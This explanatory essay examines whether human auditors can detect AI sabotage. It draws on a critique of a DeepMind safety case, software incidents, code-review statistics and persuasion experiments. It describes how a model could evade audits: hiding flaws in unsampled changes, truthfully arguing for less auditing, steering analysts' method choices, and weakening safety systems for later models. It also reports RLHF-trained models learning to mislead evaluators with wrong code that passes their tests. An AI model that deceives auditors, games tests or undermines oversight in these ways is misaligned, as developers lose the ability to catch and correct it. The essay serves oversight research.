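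The reviewers judge that the test results give moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed, and weak support to the claim that it would lack such stealth in real use. DeepMind limited the argument to this model and its immediate successors for a four-month period that ended in 2025.

The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, and they held the safety case to the standard of a real deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one. They praised DeepMind for making its reasoning explicit enough to criticize, and regarded the gaps as typical of the field. Their criticism of the premise still holds, because the safety case does not demonstrate its assumption that ordinary oversight can contain human-level sabotage, though the assumption may well be true.

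### Severe failures without stealth

The reviewers then argue that the premise is false, citing two accidents in which one bad change caused enormous damage. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million.

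The changes did so much damage because they went through a route with direct access to critical systems, and the usual checks failed to stop them even though nobody involved was hiding anything. A deliberately harmful change might only need to look like an honest mistake to get through the same way.

Defenders of the safety case could reply that neither accident was severe enough to count. The safety case doesn't define severe harm, but DeepMind has elsewhere described severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". The reviewers chose a lower threshold of $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. The CrowdStrike accident meets it, but Knight Capital lost less than half of the $1 billion. Setting the threshold high enough to exclude both accidents makes the claim about severe harm easier to defend but less useful to a developer, who presumably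 also wants to prevent a $2 billion disaster.

They could also point out that such accidents are rare among the huge number of software changes companies make. A saboteur would have to deliberately find a weak route that an honest engineer hits only by bad luck. But a model that works on thousands of changes may come across many such routes and can wait for a good one.

A better reply is to concede the point and limit the claim to models that have no access to routes like CrowdStrike's. Those models would have to get past more checks, so they would need more stealth. That seems right, but safety then depends on the restrictions as much as on the model's limited ability. The reviewers noticed this confusion in the original, which is presented as an argument about what the model cannot do but relies on human oversight to stop it.

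### Where a model is unlike an employee

Even a well-supported claim about employees might not transfer to AI. The reviewers say that AI systems can act faster and on a larger scale than employees, can produce more than people can review, and are more likely to fail in the same way at the same time.

This tendency to fail together weakens much of what protects companies from their own staff. Suppose 1% of a company's engineers are dishonest, independently of one another, and one engineer writes each change while another reviews it. Both will be dishonest for about 1 in 10,000 changes. Now suppose copies of a single model do both jobs, and the model has a 1% chance of being dishonest. The copies share the same weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned), so if one is dishonest the other probably is too, and the chance that both are dishonest is close to 1 in 100. A human auditor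 at a normal company receives work that honest colleagues have already checked extensively, but an auditor of AI work may get much less of that help.

Shared weights can also help the developer, because evidence against one copy is evidence against all of them, which is rarely true of employees. But the developer gets this benefit only after catching the first copy, and catching it helps less when the models work quickly. By the time an auditor finds the problem the next morning, the models may have finished a thousand changes.

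The reviewers add a danger that has no close counterpart among employees. A model might weaken a company's safety systems without causing any direct harm, and a later model might then exploit the weakness. This could happen even if the first model had no bad intentions, because staff who rely on it too heavily could let those systems decay. An auditor looking only for immediate damage would find nothing wrong.

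### XZ Utils

The attack on XZ Utils, which came to light in March 2024, shows that patient humans can subvert a system of human review. XZ Utils is a free compression tool found in most versions of the Linux operating system, and for years one volunteer did most of the maintenance. Someone using the name Jia Tan began making useful contributions in 2021. Other accounts, which many investigators suspect were part of the same operation, complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed the maintainer to share control. Jia Tan eventually gained the right to publish new versions, and two released in early 2024 contained a hidden back door that could have given the attackers access to many servers.

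Andres Freund, an engineer who was not reviewing the project, found the back door while investigating why remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. By then the back door had reached some test versions of Linux but few systems in everyday use.

People who trust human-level safeguards can point out that the attack failed after more than two years of work, because someone the attackers had never contacted investigated a small oddity. The attackers had no chance to persuade this person, which supports the argument that an auditor need not converse with the model. The target was also much weaker than an AI company should be, since it relied on one tired volunteer and a company would have paid reviewers.

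The case is also evidence for the more pessimistic view. The social pressure worked, and the concealment came close to working. Freund was lucky to notice the delay, and nobody can know how many similar attacks have gone unnoticed. The attackers also used persuasion earlier than in the auditing examples so far. They persuaded the maintainer to trust Jia Tan with new releases, so they did not have to talk anyone out of a finding. This lowered q, the share of the work that someone really examines, and the hidden code then only had to pass a light inspection. A developer who measures only whether auditors stand by their findings would miss this kind of influence.

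The human attackers apparently needed several fake identities and years of patience, whereas a model with access to outside accounts could play dozens of roles at once. Inside a company, a model would not need fake identities, since months of good work could persuade managers to relax their checks on it.

### Which ability arrives first

The comparison with employees works only if a model's abilities improve at roughly the same rate. A model that was only a competent engineer but could persuade almost anyone of almost anything would be unlike any employee a company has supervised. Researchers disagree about whether models will become that persuasive before or after they become far better than people at research, coding and hiding flaws.

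Those who expect strong persuasive ability to come later argue that persuasion depends on general intelligence and is unlikely to outpace it without special training. Tadepalli, whose argument fits this view, contrasts tasks that a computer can check, such as coding, with fuzzy tasks that are hard to score. He treats persuasion as a rare fuzzy task on which researchers can compare test results with real-world events. If progress on fuzzy tasks is slower than the tests suggest, models should learn to hide a flaw in code before they learn to convince an expert who has spotted one that it isn't there.

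The opposing argument is that a model doesn't need to be better than people at every kind of persuasion, because one technique that works reliably on auditors would be enough. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text to infer things about its writers, and a model might use that skill to tailor its case to a particular auditor. The evidence for this is thin so far. Simon reports that personalising messages to people's attitudes and demographics "did not do very much", and an auditor's colleagues probably know the auditor better than the model does.

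*Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that superhuman persuasion would not require psychological tricks, because the easiest way to get people to do something is to find an action that is in their interest and show them the evidence. Binder compares this to a market maker, a trader who profits by making it easier for others to buy and sell, so that everyone gains. A sufficiently intelligent AI could be superhumanly good at finding actions that benefit both itself and the person it is talking to. Honest persuasion therefore sets a minimum for how persuasive AI could become, and Binder expects that minimum to be well above human level for sufficiently intelligent models.

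This argument has an obvious limit when applied to auditing. A model could not win approval for sabotage by giving the auditor all the relevant facts, because approving it is not in the auditor's interest, but the model could truthfully argue for less auditing. When nearly 99% of flags are false alarms, as in the earlier example, a model can show with accurate figures that the reviews are expensive and almost never find anything. A developer who accepted the argument would save money but lose the protection of auditing when a model did attempt sabotage.

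Binder's argument also makes persuasion depend on intelligence, so it does not by itself imply that persuasion will arrive first. *Risks from AI persuasion* discusses whether dangerous persuasion will come before AI that strategically pursues its own goals, but it concedes that this question may receive too much attention. The bigger risks may come after developers have solved alignment in some narrow sense, if people still aren't wise enough to handle very persuasive systems.

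Strongly superhuman persuasion would do the most damage to an audit if it arrived while auditors could still find most of the flaws they looked for, because persuasion can only prevent findings that auditors would otherwise have made. In the first worked example, a fall in r from 100% to 20% would cut the chance of catching an attempt from 6% to 1.2%. If models are already so good at concealment that auditors notice only 5% of flaws, the same fall in r lowers the chance from 0.5% to 0.1%, but the audit was already close to useless.

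## The view that auditors are overwhelmed before they are persuaded

Some researchers expect auditors to stop reading a model's work carefully before the model becomes good at persuading them or hiding things from them. AI systems produce more than people can check, reviewers under pressure approve whatever looks normal, and a long run of good work makes checking feel pointless. Even crude sabotage could then get through because nobody checks the work. Arguments about persuasion and concealment, by contrast, usually assume that the auditor reads carefully.

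This view predicts that q and d in the formula q × d × r fall as output grows, leaving few findings for a model to argue away. Most of the evidence comes from software companies, where a developer submits a change as a *pull request* and a colleague can review it before it joins the shared code.

### How volume weakens a check

Suppose a reviewer has eight hours a week to check 40 changes, or 12 minutes for each. If the number of changes doubles, the reviewer can either check half of them properly, which halves q, or spend six minutes on each, which lowers d. A second reviewer would solve the problem, but companies adopt AI partly so that output can grow faster than staff. Each check may also have to cover more. In an earlier study of its own staff, Anthropic found that the number of actions its coding tool took between human inputs rose from about 10 to about 20 within six months.

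Reviewers short of time look for quick signs of quality. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* collects studies in which people took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. Experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time and often give the right answer. But if the same model writes the code and the tests, it controls the sign the reviewer relies on.

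Reviewers may not look at those tests either. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) examined open-source projects that accept some pull requests without review. For pull requests from AI agents, the no-review rate was 69% for tests and 25% for bug fixes, while for people's pull requests it was 8% to 14% for every type of change. Reviewers seem to save their attention for the changes they consider risky. That is reasonable if the concern is accidental errors, but it means that later reviewers will trust tests nobody has reviewed.

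A clean record then makes the shortcuts feel safe. An auditor who has read 300 changes and found nothing harmful can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the model's changes are harmful, but only if the auditor would have noticed every harmful one. If the auditor notices only 20% of them, the auditor can be equally confident only that the rate is below about 5%. The record is also very little evidence of what a model will do if it is waiting for a better opportunity. Kasneci and Kasneci call relying on a model more than the evidence justifies "calibration debt".

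Auditors may also lose the skill to check work unaided. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors in four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced an AI tool for spotting growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of these examinations before the tool was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

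### A company that doubled its output

The best measurements of review under pressure come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output of accepted pull requests within a year. By the end of the study, AI had written about 90% of pull requests.

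| Measure | Before the target | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer reached 2.09 times its earlier level. The company had also grown, so total pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers rose by a factor of only 1.5. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to handle, and the typical pull request was longer.

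These figures imply that the number of pull requests no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold, because their share nearly tripled (from 11% to 32%) while the total more than tripled. The number with a written human comment rose about 1.7-fold, close to the growth in reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and silent approvals roughly doubled. Each reviewer seems to have spread a fixed amount of careful attention over a growing number of pull requests. A silent approval may follow a careful reading, so the share of pull requests with comments probably understates q.

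Reviewers at this company do not seem to have trusted AI's code more than people's. When He and colleagues compared pull requests submitted by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those written by AI were just as likely to get a human review. They also drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to acceptance. Review declined for both human-written and AI-written code, which suggests overload rather than misplaced faith in AI. Part of the decline was deliberate, because the company began to let an automatic system approve some changes.

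Data from other organisations are similarly mixed. Bodkin and colleagues measured review at 224 organisations, mostly prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting by contributor rather than by pull request removed that gap, so it may come from a few very active people. The review rate for contributors the study calls "fleet operators" fell below 30%, or to 40% among repositories that were active throughout. But it was only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so these contributors had received relatively little review even then.

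### The reading load at Anthropic

A company that builds frontier models faces a larger version of the same problem. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, agents were working six hours for every hour worked by the employees directing them. In research teams the ratio was 19 to one, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*.

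*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) estimates how long employees would need to read everything their agents write in a week, assuming 250 words a minute and 0.75 words per token (the unit of text a model produces). Marketing staff would need 12 hours, legal and policy staff 26, and finance staff 43. Engineers and researchers would need 424 hours, but a week has only 168. An engineer who spent a 40-hour week reading would get through about 9% of the material.

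This overstates the problem in one respect, because much of the text records intermediate steps, which an auditor could skip to read only the finished change. But sabotage may be visible only in those steps, and following the logic of unfamiliar code takes longer than reading ordinary prose at 250 words a minute.

The agents also create pressure to decide quickly. They spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person, so a reviewer who stops to think holds up the work. One engineer quoted by Hochstein complained that agents present trivial and urgent requests with the same level of concern. An auditor can't prioritize such requests without opening each one.

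### What reviewers catch when they do look

d is often low even when reviewers have time and know to look for problems. Edmundson and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security holes. None of them found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not reliably better. Those who reported more real holes also tended to report more false ones, so reviewers may differ partly in how readily they report a problem.

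Research is no easier to check. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Schroter and colleagues sent 607 reviewers for a medical journal a paper in which they had planted nine major errors. The reviewers found 2.58 of the nine on average, or 29%, and training made little difference on later papers. If auditors of AI research did no better, d in the earlier example would be 29% instead of 60%. With q still at 10%, the chance of a catch would be about 3% per attempt instead of 6%, even if the model made no attempt to persuade the auditors.

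Automated review can help people find more problems, but not necessarily the serious ones. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano et al., 2025) compared how 29 experts reviewed programs with and without an AI-written review to start from. Those who had the AI review found more minor issues but no more severe ones, and they saved no time. They concentrated on the places the AI had pointed to instead of searching the rest of the code. An auditor who works this way will tend to miss whatever the automatic reviewer misses, so the second check adds less protection than it appears to.

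Wrong advice can do more damage than no advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists 50 breast scans to classify, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. A label was enough to lower d, even for experts working within their own specialty, without any argument or months of building trust.

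### Whether flat revert rates are reassuring

The main evidence against this view is that code quality does not seem to have collapsed. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly. After an AI-written change went in, its author was no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. The share of pull requests the company accepted fell gradually from 91% to 85%, so reviewers were not simply approving everything. Anthropic's researchers found no significant difference in how often engineers later deleted or reversed AI-written and human-written code.

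Some evidence also suggests that reviewers take more care with AI's work. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied drew more comments than those from people, although projects accepted the agents' pull requests faster. But comment counts can mislead, since bots wrote about half of all review comments at He and colleagues' company. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people produced with AI in open-source projects closed without explicit review.

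Flat revert rates could mean that thinner review does no harm, either because models now make fewer mistakes or because automatic reviewers catch more of them. That would be good for ordinary software quality but would show little about protection against sabotage. Suppose 5% of changes used to contain an accidental fault and reviewers caught 60% of these faults, so that 20 got through in every 1,000 changes. Now suppose better models and automatic checks cut the share of faulty changes to 2.5%, while hurried reviewers catch only 20% of the faults. Again 20 get through, and the revert rate stays the same. But if a model hides a flaw that only a person would notice, the chance of catching it has fallen from 60% to 20%.

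Reverts also reflect only faults that someone eventually notices, and a well-hidden flaw might never cause a visible failure. He and colleagues warn that their measures cover a short period and miss many defects and incidents. Seeded faults would measure more directly whether the audit itself has weakened.

### Reading a sample

An AI developer could have its auditors read only a sample of changes, just as tax authorities and financial auditors rely on samples. Suppose an auditor has ten hours for 100 changes, and r is 100%. The values of d in this table are invented, but they follow a plausible pattern in which an auditor needs several minutes to understand a change before noticing anything subtle.

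| Plan | Time per change | q | d | Catch per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skim all 100 changes | 6 minutes | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Read 20 at random | 30 minutes | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| Read 10 at random | 60 minutes | 10% | 60% | 6% |

Reading 20 changes properly beats skimming all 100, because the extra time raises d by more than the smaller sample lowers q. Reading only ten loses some of that gain. The result depends on how hard the flaws are to see. If a six-minute skim caught 10% of them, skimming everything would be the best of the three plans.

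Growth in a model's output also doesn't have to delay the discovery of a harmful change if the auditor samples at random. Suppose that 1% of the model's changes are harmful, and that the auditor reads 20 randomly chosen changes a week and notices 40% of the harmful ones among them. If the model makes 100 changes a week, one is harmful and the auditor has an 8% chance of catching it, so the first catch takes about 12 weeks on average. If output doubles and the auditor still reads 20 changes, there are two harmful changes a week, each with a 4% chance of being caught. The first catch still takes about 12 weeks on average, but about twice as many harmful changes have gone through by then.

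An auditor can do better than a random sample by reading the riskiest changes first. If the 20 riskiest changes contained half of all sabotage attempts, the chance of catching an attempt would rise from 8% to 20%. But a model that could predict which changes would be read could hide its sabotage in the others, and the chance would fall to zero. Choosing part of the sample at random keeps the chance above zero, though the auditor then spends some time on changes that look harmless.

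### A limit that depends on staffing

If this view is right, no single level of model capability marks the point where human auditing fails. If two developers used the same model, the one with more auditors or less output would have the more reliable audit. The company in He and colleagues' study would have needed about twice the reviewers it ended with to keep up with its growth in pull requests. It could instead have slowed down, but then it would have missed the target that had led it to push AI use.

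Capability still matters, mainly because more capable agents work longer without help and produce more. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the number of code changes per engineer at Anthropic rose about 5.1 times, according to Financial Express. An engineer who had been spending four hours a week reviewing colleagues' changes would have needed about 20 hours by May to give each change the same attention. Few companies could keep adding reviewers at that rate, and even fewer could find people who understand the work well enough to spot a subtle flaw.

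Current hiring may make the shortage worse later. Junior employees' share of Anthropic's technical hires has fallen from 27% to 9%, partly because agents now do much of the work that juniors did. Hochstein points out that senior engineers have to start as junior ones. If other companies hire in the same way, fewer people will learn to judge code by writing it, and developers may have few skilled auditors to choose from when the auditing workload is largest.

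## Whether skill at changing opinions carries over to expert checking

Hackenburg and colleagues compared how well AI systems and people persuade the same kind of listener. An audit also depends on how well the auditor resists persuasion, which their comparison was not designed to measure. A model could be more persuasive than anyone the auditor has dealt with and still fail to talk the auditor out of a finding when the evidence for it is clear.

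Suppose a model's odds of persuading any given listener (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing) are three times those of a skilled human persuader. The table applies that advantage to three invented listeners and uses the results in the earlier example, with q at 10% and d at 60%.

| Listener | Gives way to the human | Gives way to the model | r against the model | Catch per attempt |
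|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easily moved | 50% | 75% | 25% | 1.5% |
| Harder to move | 20% | 43% | 57% | 3.4% |
| Very hard to move | 5% | 14% | 86% | 5.2% |

The model beats the human by the same factor in every row, but the audit in the bottom row is more than three times as reliable as the one in the top row. Only tests on people who resemble auditors can show which row is realistic. Such tests could also check the table's assumption that the model's advantage stays the same with expert listeners.

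### How an auditor differs from a survey participant

Unlike the participants in those experiments, an auditor usually knows the subject well, can test the work, has a reason to be suspicious and is responsible for the outcome. However, an expert can be persuaded by a technical excuse that would mean nothing to a layperson, and suspicion is hard to maintain when nearly every flag turns out to be a false alarm. An auditor who expects to answer for a decision may also look for a justification that will sound good later, and a model can supply one.

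### Professional analysts and an agent with a hidden preference

On 27 October 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that tested professionals directly, according to The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*. Anthropic researchers Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin recruited 61 analysts experienced in causal inference, the use of data to work out what causes what. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that 50 of them used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the model Claude Opus 4.8. The other 11 chose to work without an agent.

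Each analyst advised a fictional farming cooperative on whether its advisory programme worked and whether to expand it. The analyst had to make four choices of method, each between two reasonable options: how to measure productivity (yield per hectare or per unit of input), which farms to estimate the effect for (all the cooperative's farms or only those in the programme), how to compare results, and how to weight the data.

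The researchers secretly instructed the agents to favour one option in each choice, which they picked by coin toss. An agent had to argue for its option without misrepresenting the data and change its position if the evidence went against it.

Because a coin toss decided which option each agent argued for, an agent with no influence would match the analyst's choice 50% of the time, whatever analysts preferred. For example, if 80% of analysts would choose yield per hectare on their own, agents arguing for it would match 80% of the time and agents arguing against it 20%, which averages to 50%. The agents actually matched the analyst's choice in 86% of cases. On average, therefore, 86% of analysts chose an option when the agent argued for it and 14% when the agent argued against it, a difference of 72 percentage points.

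Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* reports that analysts followed the agent 92% of the time on the measure of productivity, 90% on weighting, 82% on the method of comparison and 81% on which farms to include. The influence was therefore strong on all four choices and did not come from a single obscure technical one.

Some analysts had stated a preference before the agent made its case. They switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other option and 6% of the time when it agreed with them. The 6% is a baseline for how often people change their minds anyway, so most of the switching came from the agent's disagreement.

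Analysts who stated a preference and then met opposition kept it 40% of the time, while 58% of the students tested by Jones and colleagues kept a correct answer when an assistant argued against it. The analysts were choosing between two reasonable options and could switch without accepting anything false, whereas a student who switched had to give up a right answer. The difference in rates therefore doesn't mean that professionals are easier to persuade than students.

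### Borrowed reasons

When the analysts later explained their choices, 77% used the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% explicitly credited the agent. A developer may ask auditors to record why they accepted a piece of work, and then treat the record as evidence of independent judgement. If the auditors have done what these analysts did, a second reviewer could mistake the untrusted model's arguments for the auditor's own.

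Asking auditors whether the model influenced them may not help much either. After the task, 52% of the analysts who answered a questionnaire considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. Obozrevatel reports that the agent had influenced these analysts' decisions about as much as it influenced the decisions of those who acknowledged its leading role. Analysts who followed the agent closely were also about as confident as the rest.

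Three of the 50 analysts who used the agent made serious errors of method, compared with six of the 11 who worked without it. The agent's users also finished faster, in a median of 65 minutes instead of 90. But the 11 had chosen to work alone and had less experience on average, so the agent may not have caused either difference. An auditor would still find it hard to justify ignoring an assistant that seems to save time and prevent mistakes.

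### Why defensible choices still matter

Neither option was wrong, so the experiment could not measure how often experts would approve work containing a fault they had already noticed. The analysts were also doing an analysis with an assistant rather than inspecting finished work from a system they had reason to distrust. The researchers strengthened the agents' preferences to make the effect measurable, and tested only one task in one profession.

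The experiment shows how much influence an agent can have while telling the truth about the data. An untrusted model attempting sabotage might have more, because it could add false claims when true ones were not enough. It could also have less, because false claims give the auditor something to disprove.

Choices can also be harmful when none of the options is wrong. A model could steer an analysis toward a particular result through a series of choices that an expert would accept one by one. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) tested this possibility with AI agents. It gave them the same data and the same question but instructed them to hold opposing prior beliefs. Across political science, public health, psychology and biology, the agents reported different conclusions, often opposite ones. The paper's main concern is that AI makes selective analysis easier to do and harder to detect.

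Suppose a programme is worth expanding if it raises yields by about 3–4%, the threshold in Anthropic's experiment. Suppose also that the middle estimate is 3.5% and each of the four choices moves it up or down by half a percentage point. The 16 combinations then give estimates from 1.5% to 5.5%. An agent that got its way on all four choices could move the estimate clearly above or below the threshold through steps that each look reasonable. If the choices were independent, the follow rates above imply that about 55% of analysts would side with the agent on all four, compared with about 6% if it had no influence.

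The same technique could make a safety measure look useless or a dangerous model look harmless. An auditor might find no mistake in such an analysis. Obozrevatel reports that the researchers are concerned about AI safety research, where agents already run experiments and analyse the results. Human checks are meant to test that work independently, but they are no longer independent if the people doing them rely on the models' conclusions.

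### A weaker effect on the final recommendation

The agent had much less influence over the recommendation. When it favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured the other position. This 18-point difference is a quarter of the 72-point effect on the choices of method.

The result is also statistically uncertain. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports two tests of the agent's effect on a broader measure of the recommendation. Without adjustment, the p-value (the probability of an effect at least this large if the agent had none) was 0.037, below the usual threshold of 0.05. In the main analysis, which adjusted for some of the participants' characteristics, it was 0.069. Both tests counted only effects in the expected direction, which makes the threshold easier to reach.

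The researchers' explanation is that by this stage the analysts had numerical results and a threshold to compare them with. An argument for expansion is hard to make when the estimate is 1% and the rule requires at least 3%. The agent could still influence the recommendation indirectly, because the estimate depended on the earlier choices, but the 18 points already include any such influence. In this task, changing the method apparently did not change the answer often enough to give the agent much control over the outcome.

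An auditor with a pass mark is in a similar position. If a code change must run in under two seconds and takes three, the model can explain the delay, but the change still fails. To get it passed, the model would have to argue about how to measure the time, and Anthropic's analysts usually followed the agent on choices of that kind.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

The best starting point for evidence on people approving definitely wrong answers is an older experiment. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method that rewards a model for answers people rate highly, would teach a model to be right or only to look right. They did not instruct the models to deceive.

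In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide. In the other task, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it and write tests. Participants earned more money for correct verdicts.

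The researchers compared each model before and after training. They trained two versions of the question-answering model, one rewarded by a system that imitated people's judgements on this task and the other by a system based on general user preferences.

| Task | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% |
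| Questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks themselves. If an auditor accepted only the programs these evaluators approved, the chance of stopping a wrong program would fall from about 70% to 52%. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators' overall error rate on questions rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance.

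The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness doesn't explain the result. Rewarding the model for human approval appears to be the cause. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for correct outputs instead, its wrong outputs misled people far less often.

The programming result matters more for auditing because the evaluators could check the work and still went wrong. Before the main experiment, the researchers had found that people usually wrote two or three simple tests for each program, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in each problem's standard set. The trained model learned to write wrong programs that passed every test its evaluators wrote, usually between three and five. In one example, its program passed only 26.8% of the standard tests, while the untrained model's program passed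 58.3% but failed the first test the evaluator tried.

The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had more complicated logic and fewer separate functions, so evaluators relied more on tests that the model had in effect learned to pass. In the question task, the trained model invented statistics or selected quotations that seemed to support its answer. It also argued more consistently, while the untrained model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other.

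The models were small by 2024 standards, with seven billion parameters each, and the evaluators were not professional auditors. Wen and colleagues did not vary the evaluators' skill, so the experiment cannot show how much expertise would have helped. It also mixes d with r, because evaluators in the question-answering task read the model's argument along with its answer. But it shows that a model can become harder to audit without becoming more capable at the task, and without anyone intending it.

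### What later experiments add

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) later asked people to judge AI answers they could not verify directly. Showing them the model's reasoning, a summary of it or an explanation written afterwards could make them worse at detecting wrong answers. An explanation that covered both the merits and the faults of an answer produced the least unwarranted trust, but leaving out the faults would help a model hide sabotage.

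*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people evaluating AI answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. A model can improve all three without making the answer more accurate.

Yet people often do better with an AI's analysis than without it. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), participants answered questions, read an AI's analysis and could then revise their answers. Their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. Some said they had deferred to the analysis because they saw it as a reliable or expert source.

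That gain is consistent with the danger to an audit. A rise of about 12 points could come from correcting 20 answers in every 100 and making eight correct ones wrong. That would be an improvement for most work, but it could make an audit worse if the eight included the sabotage, and a reader who defers to the source could not tell those eight from the other 20.

In July 2026 Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro released a harsher test, which TecnoAndroid describes. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always answer "I don't know". Those who saw the AI's deliberately wrong suggestions chose that option much less often. Their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

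This is limited evidence against the hope that accountability will protect auditors. The experiment's penalty was small compared with a threat to someone's career, and the questions were too difficult for many people to answer alone. Caring more about the answer might make little difference for an auditor in a similar position, with a deadline and no independent way to check.

### Expertise and warnings

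Expertise seems to offer some protection against being swayed by an AI. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) compared 88 self-described advanced or expert investors with 152 self-described beginners or intermediates. The more experienced group moved less towards an AI's advice and felt less influenced by it. They also rated the AI higher on moral trust, so their resistance apparently did not come from thinking worse of it. The comparison was exploratory, and people can misjudge their own expertise.

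*Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) collects opposing evidence. In one experiment, estate agents with an average of seven to nine years' experience saw property listings with prices that researchers had altered. The prices influenced the agents' judgements as much as they influenced undergraduates' judgements. The students admitted this, but the agents mostly denied it and credited their professional judgement. In another study, 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer assistance. The six most skilled were worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used it.

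Requarth's explanation is that an expert can recognise a bad suggestion without noticing that the suggestions have changed which questions seem worth asking. An auditor might correctly reject a model's justification for one odd function and still be convinced that the function was the only part worth examining. This would lower d for everything else the auditor read that day.

Most of these examples involve a misleading number or a computer's mark on an image. None involves an expert defending a finding against a model that tries to explain it away. Six mammogram readers are also too few to support a general claim about skill. Requarth points out that nobody has tracked whether scientists' thinking changes without their noticing when they use AI in their own field, and accepts that scientific training might give some protection.

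Warnings have also worked poorly. Requarth describes a *Science Advances* study in which people wrote essays about contentious issues such as the death penalty while a biased AI system suggested text. Their attitudes shifted towards the system's bias, and neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards prevented this. In a 1997 experiment by B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass, a computer praised people for their performance in a guessing game. The players rated themselves more highly even when the researchers had told them repeatedly that the praise was unrelated to how they played.

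Those warnings were about influence in general. An auditor might respond better to a specific warning, such as one that 1 in 20 changes contains a planted flaw, because the auditor would know what to look for. It is unclear whether this would help against a model with a good excuse for the flaw.

A case from outside the laboratory is more encouraging. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in August 2026 that an AI agent had failed to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code, according to Willison's weblog. But a single failure is very weak evidence of how often maintainers resist, because some attempts would fail even if nine in ten succeeded. An attempt that fooled a maintainer completely might also never be reported.

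### Which audits look exposed

An audit is most vulnerable when the auditor has to judge whether an unusual choice was reasonable, such as which cases to exclude from a safety test, which baseline to compare a result with, or whether a strange design is worth its drawbacks. Anthropic's analysts usually went along with the agent on such decisions.

Auditors are also vulnerable to plausible excuses. If a model's stated reason for disabling a check is that the check kept failing because of an unrelated problem, verifying this may take an hour. An auditor who accepts the excuse without investigating is like the people who judged AI answers they could not verify, and the explanation may make the error harder to see.

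Audits seem more reliable when the auditor can settle a question empirically, for example by testing the program or by repeating the original experiment with a method and pass mark that the developer fixed in advance. A clear, repeatable failure should keep r high, even when the model is very persuasive.

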